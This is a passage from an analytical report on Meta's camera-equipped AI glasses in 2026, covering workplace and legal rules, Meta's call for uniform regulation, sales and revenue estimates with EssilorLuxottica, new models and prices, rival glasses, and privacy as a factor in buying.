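Such rules are hard to enforce because most people aren't confident they can tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. The rules also affect people who need prescription lenses. A visitor can leave a phone in a locker, but a short-sighted visitor whose only glasses have a camera may not be able to see the stage without them.

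The law firm Stephenson Harwood warns employers that a worker who uses the glasses to translate a conversation could send trade secrets to an outside company, and that secretly filming colleagues could amount to harassment. It also warns British employers against a blanket ban, because the Equality Act 2010 requires them to make reasonable adjustments for disabled staff, and the glasses may be one for a blind employee. A sensible employer would probably ban the glasses by default and agree exceptions, perhaps with the camera off in certain meetings.

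Legislators have moved more slowly than venues. Congress does not appear to have passed any law specifically about camera glasses, and the senators who questioned Meta in November asked for information. Existing voyeurism laws cover some of the worst conduct, but they mostly concern nudity or places such as changing rooms, so they usually don't help a clothed woman whom a stranger films on the pavement.

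### Himel's case for uniform rules

Himel told Song at the June launch that Meta wanted "a uniform way of handling things". He said customers would have a bad experience if they bought the glasses and then discovered that some public places had banned them. He argued that if rules differ between states or venues, people will struggle to follow them, and Meta will struggle too, "because then we can't build one thing".

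The first half of this is fair. A wearer driving from Illinois to Indiana can't be expected to know how each state treats a recorded conversation, and a bystander would also benefit from knowing what the glasses may do. One mandatory rule for all makers, for instance about when the light comes on, would be easier to learn than a different rule for each brand.

The engineering argument is weaker, because Meta already offers different features in different places. It released Live AI only in the United States and Canada, and it introduced walking directions country by country. It can also restrict features where a stricter law requires it.

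Himel also conflated differences between states, which are often accidents of politics, with differences between places, which usually have a reason. A swimming pool and a public square should have different camera policies, and a uniform rule that prevented the pool from banning cameras would be bad.

The disagreement is about how strict the common rule would be. Meta could achieve uniformity by applying Illinois's consent requirement everywhere, but Himel presumably does not mean that. A weak federal law that overrode the states would also be uniform, and it would remove the statute behind Meta's $650 million settlement. Himel said only that Meta hoped to steer the discussion towards consistent policies that give people "a lot of value" and let them feel comfortable. Privacy campaigners have little reason to give up existing state laws until Meta says which protections it would accept.

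## Sales, prices and competitors since the launch

Meta has kept selling its glasses despite the lawsuits, and since June it has lowered the starting price again and added several models. It is harder to tell whether the lower price has brought AI glasses to more people, because neither Meta nor EssilorLuxottica appears to have published separate sales figures for the own-brand line. Most of the evidence comes from results that combine that line with other products.

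### Meta's position before the price cut

Meta and EssilorLuxottica together had about 82% of the world smart glasses market in the second half of 2025, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in The Next Web's *Meta launches its own smart glasses brand at $299*. Counterpoint put Meta's share at about 73% in the first half of that year, so its lead was already growing at Ray-Ban prices, before the $299 glasses launched.

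Meta could sell more glasses even if its market share fell. If the market grew by half and Meta's share dropped from 82% to 70%, Meta would sell about 28% more. This could easily happen as Google and others enter the market.

Shipments, sales to customers and active use are easy to confuse. Shipments are the glasses that leave the manufacturer. Sales to customers come later, sometimes by months, because shops hold stock. Active use is lower than sales because some owners stop wearing their glasses. In a hypothetical case, a company might ship 100 pairs, of which customers buy 85 and still wear 60 a year later.

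Counterpoint's market shares are based on shipments. EssilorLuxottica counted its 7 million pairs for 2025 as "units sold", but it supplies independent opticians as well as its own shops, so some may still have been on opticians' shelves at the end of the year. Neither figure measures active use, which matters most to bystanders because only glasses in use can film them.

### The first full quarter

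On 28 July, EssilorLuxottica's chief executive, Francesco Milleri, told analysts that the work with Meta was meant to reach a new kind of customer, more price-sensitive and perhaps younger, according to Radiocor's *Essilux*. He also said that July had been excellent for the company as a whole.

Results for the glasses were weaker in July to September, the first full quarter with Meta Glasses on sale. EssilorLuxottica (2026) reported that revenue from wearables grew by 20% at constant exchange rates. Sales of AI glasses had grown far faster in 2025. KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries* noted that sales of the Ray-Ban glasses made with Meta had slowed from earlier in the year, and that ordinary eyewear had driven the company's growth instead.

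The wearables figure also includes Nuance Audio, EssilorLuxottica's glasses with built-in hearing aids (EconoTimes, *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds*, 2026), so AI glasses alone could have grown by somewhat more or less than 20%. The company released an improved version of Nuance Audio in mid-September.

Wearables are still a small part of the company's revenue. Total revenue grew by 7.2% and the traditional business by more than 6%. Those rates are consistent with 20% growth in wearables only if wearables made up no more than roughly 9% of revenue in the same quarter of 2025.

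### Why 20% more revenue may mean more than 20% more glasses

Revenue grows more slowly than the number of pairs sold when customers move to cheaper models. Suppose every buyer chose a $379 Ray-Ban a year earlier, and a third now choose a $299 pair instead. The average price falls from $379 to about $352, or 7%. To raise revenue by 20%, the company would have to sell about 29% more pairs.

The $799 Ray-Ban Display raises the average price, but EssilorLuxottica may earn less from a pair sold on Meta's website than from one sold at LensCrafters. A shift towards Meta's brand could therefore hold back EssilorLuxottica's revenue even if the total number of wearers rose.

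The comparison with 2025 was also difficult because the Oakley HSTN was new that summer and the Ray-Ban Gen 2 arrived in September. Some customers may also have put off buying in the summer of 2026 because they expected new models in the autumn. Bernstein analysts told clients that the comparison would be even harder in the fourth quarter.

More people were probably buying AI glasses than a year before, but the cheaper line did not produce an obvious surge. The slowdown in the quarter when the price fell is at least some evidence against the idea that price was the main thing keeping buyers away.

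### What Meta's losses say about a pair of glasses

Meta's Reality Labs division, which makes the glasses, lost $4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it lost $4.13 billion on revenue of $443 million, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). Revenue fell 6% from a year earlier because Meta sold fewer Quest virtual reality headsets, and growth in AI glasses offset only part of that decline. The third-quarter loss was a little smaller than the $4.4 billion loss a year earlier, reported in Android Central's *Reality Labs, taxes hit Meta hard in Q3 2025 earnings* (2025).

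Reality Labs pays for the Quest, research and devices that may not go on sale for years, as well as the glasses, so its loss does not show that Meta loses money on each pair. Its costs in the third quarter were about $4.57 billion, the loss plus the revenue.

If Meta sold 2 million pairs in a quarter, the difference between making $50 and losing $50 on each pair would change the division's result by $200 million. That is less than 5% of the division's costs, so nobody could tell from the published total whether the glasses were making money.

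The revenue figure is also hard to interpret, because the companies do not appear to have disclosed how they divide what customers pay. EssilorLuxottica sold an average of about 1.75 million pairs a quarter in 2025. At $299 each, customers would have paid around $523 million for that many, more than Reality Labs' entire revenue in the third quarter of 2026, headsets included. Unless sales have fallen well below last year's average, much of what customers pay must go to EssilorLuxottica and the shops.

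Meta expects Reality Labs to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. Output Lag attributes the expected drop to a shift in spending towards AI, so a smaller loss in 2027 wouldn't show that the glasses had started to make money.

### New buyers or former Ray-Ban buyers

The Next Web said "the central question" was whether the cheaper line would expand the market or take sales from the Ray-Bans. The cheaper line probably did both.

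In a hypothetical example, the partners make $100 on a Ray-Ban pair and $60 on a Meta pair. If 100 people buy Meta Glasses, the partners earn $6,000. If 40 of them would otherwise have bought Ray-Bans, the partners give up $4,000 and are still $2,000 better off. They break even if 60 buyers would otherwise have bought Ray-Bans, and lose money on the new line if more would have.

Meta and EssilorLuxottica may have different break-even points. EssilorLuxottica loses a sale for Ray-Ban, its most famous brand, each time a customer switches to Meta's own brand. Meta gains that customer and might accept a smaller profit in return. It also has more to gain than an eyewear company from people using its assistant.

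The slower growth in Ray-Ban Meta sales just after the cheaper line arrived could mean that some customers switched to it. It could also reflect the difficult comparison, or buyers put off by a summer of news about covert filming. Separating these explanations would require sales by brand and a survey asking buyers of Meta Glasses what they would have bought instead. Meta could easily run such a survey, because every owner who uses the assistant has its app.

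### Prices and models since June

The $299 starting price lasted three months. At its Connect conference on 23 September, Meta announced a new version of the Adventurer for $249, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Meta's newest smart glasses are its most affordable ones yet*. This was Meta's lowest list price for smart glasses, although its 2023 Ray-Bans had been discounted to as little as $224 during the June launch.

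At the other end of Meta's range, the Ray-Ban Meta Gen 3 costs $449, $70 more than the Gen 2 did at launch. It has a slimmer frame and a nine-hour battery, but the same 12-megapixel camera and 3K video. Tom's Guide's *Ray-Ban Meta (gen 3) smart glasses* also reported that the privacy controls had not changed.

| Model | US starting price | Camera | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventurer and Fury | $299 | Yes | June 2026 |
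| Kylie edition | $399 | Yes | June 2026 |
| Adventurer, new version | $249 | Yes | September 2026 |
| Ray-Ban Meta Audio | $349 | No | September 2026 |
| Ray-Ban Meta Gen 3 | $449 | Yes | September 2026 |

By the end of September, the newest standard Ray-Bans cost $449, while the cheapest Meta Glasses cost $249, a much wider gap than in June. The gap fits the order Himel described at the launch, with Meta's own brand at the bottom. It may reduce switching, since fewer people hesitate between products so far apart in price, but it also makes the Ray-Ban name look expensive to anyone who cares mainly about the camera.

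In addition to the Kylie Jenner edition, Meta announced glasses with Lisa, the Thai singer from the K-pop group Blackpink. The Lisa glasses have custom design details and come with charms for the case.

EssilorLuxottica expects the range to exceed 100 combinations of model and style by the end of 2026. According to Radiocor's *EssilorLuxottica*, the companies also plan to sell AI glasses in ten more markets, including Poland, Indonesia, South Africa and the Philippines. The Ray-Ban Display went on sale in Britain and Canada, and advance orders are due to follow in France, Italy and Germany. This expansion will probably raise sales whatever happens to prices, making it even harder to isolate the effect of the $249 model.

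Meta also showed its VR Glasses at Connect, which are not part of this range. They are a light virtual reality headset for watching films or working on virtual screens, and they connect by cable to a separate computer. They are due in spring 2027 for $1,299.99.

### Paying more to avoid the camera

The Ray-Ban Meta Audio was Meta's first pair of smart glasses without a camera (Campbell, *Meta announces Ray-Ban Meta Audio, its first smart glasses without a camera*, 2026). Meta began taking orders in September and planned to ship the glasses from 13 October (TechSpot, *Meta's new smart glasses skip the cameras*, 2026). EssilorLuxottica describes the frames as thinner and lighter than the camera models.

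The camera-free Ray-Bans cost $100 less than the Gen 3. But Meta's cheapest talking glasses have a camera and cost $249, so a buyer who objects to the camera has to pay $100 more than that. Meta has not announced a camera-free pair under its own brand. That would be the obvious model to add if it wanted to offer the choice to the price-sensitive customers Milleri described.

Sales of the Audio could also provide better evidence of attitudes to privacy than most surveys. If many people choose it over the Gen 3, some of them presumably don't want to wear a camera. Sales alone wouldn't show how many, because others will choose it for its price or weight.

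### What rivals offer

The Next Web contrasted the $299 glasses with Snap's $2,195 Specs, which launched a week earlier, but acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect. Specs overlay coloured digital images on the wearer's surroundings across a 51-degree field of view. Meta's closest product is the $799 Ray-Ban Display, whose small screen covers about 20 degrees in one eye. Specs cost nearly three times as much as the Ray-Ban Display and have a far more ambitious display. Few people considering an Adventurer will also consider Specs.

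Google is a more direct threat. It is working with Samsung on the technology and with Gentle Monster and Warby Parker on the frames. In December 2025 Google described two kinds of glasses, one with a camera, speakers and microphones but no screen, and one with a display in the lens. Both use Gemini, Google's assistant. KSL reported that, as of October, Google planned to launch its Gemini glasses by the end of 2026.

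Like Meta, Google has let eyewear companies design the frames. One of them, Warby Parker, has its own shops in the United States and fits prescription lenses, so Meta would lose some of the advantage it gets from LensCrafters. Google also controls Android, and an assistant that can use the wearer's calendar, maps and email may be more useful than one that is slightly better at recognising objects.

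Apple has the same advantage with the iPhone. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that Apple had paused work on a lighter Vision Pro headset to concentrate on glasses. The first pair would have no display, and Apple hoped to show it in 2026 and sell it in 2027. Apple does not appear to have announced any glasses by early December 2026, so these dates are still only reported and could slip.

The table gives launch prices, and for the Chinese models the dollar figures are approximate conversions.

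| Glasses | Starting price | Display | Camera | Assistant | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Adventurer, new version | $249 | No | Yes | Meta AI | September 2026 |
| Snap Specs | $2,195 | Colour, 51 degrees | Yes | Snap's own | June 2026 |
| Google and partners, first type | – | No | Yes | Gemini | Due by end of 2026 |
| Apple, as reported | – | No | Yes | Siri | 2027 |
| Xiaomi AI Glasses | 1,999 yuan ($280) | No | Yes | XiaoAi | June 2025 |
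| Alibaba Quark G1 | 1,899 yuan ($270) | No | Yes | Qwen | November 2025 |
| Alibaba Quark S1 | 3,799 yuan ($540) | Yes | Yes | Qwen | November 2025 |
| Rokid Glasses | $599 | Green text and graphics | Yes | Several, including ChatGPT | 2025 |

A year before Meta Glasses existed, Xiaomi was selling camera glasses for less than $299, so Meta's June price was low for a Western brand but not for camera glasses in general. Xiaomi and Alibaba sell mainly in China, where Meta does not offer its glasses, and they have so far competed very little with Meta for customers. Rokid sells abroad, and its glasses with a single-colour display cost $200 less than Meta's display glasses.

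KSL quoted the Bernstein analysts as saying it made sense for EssilorLuxottica to be conservative about the fourth quarter because Google was about to enter the market. Google's arrival might also bring in people who would never buy glasses from Meta, some of whom object to the company rather than to the camera.

### Privacy as a reason not to buy

EssilorLuxottica's shares rose by more than 14% during trading on 21 October because its results beat expectations, but they had lost nearly half their value since reaching a record a year earlier. Analysts blamed the decline on concerns about the company's governance and about the glasses, particularly privacy and sales expectations. The unresolved lawsuits add to the risk for investors. EconoTimes also reported in October that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, had recommended clearer recording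 indicators. Meeting that recommendation could require hardware changes.

Share prices reflect investors' fears, though, and customers may be less worried. In the Chinese survey by Wang and colleagues, only about a third of current and potential wearers thought the recording light was enough. Many people are evidently willing to consider the product despite doubting its main safeguard.

This is also a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people whether privacy would stop them from buying. Saying yes doesn't commit them to anything, and some who say it will buy the glasses when a friend has a pair or the price drops. Others will say no and still never buy, because they don't wear glasses or see no use for an assistant. It would be more reliable to show people the same frame with and without a camera, at different prices, and ask them to choose. If most of them would pay extra to leave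 the camera out, Meta would learn that its cheapest glasses have the wrong specification for part of its target market.
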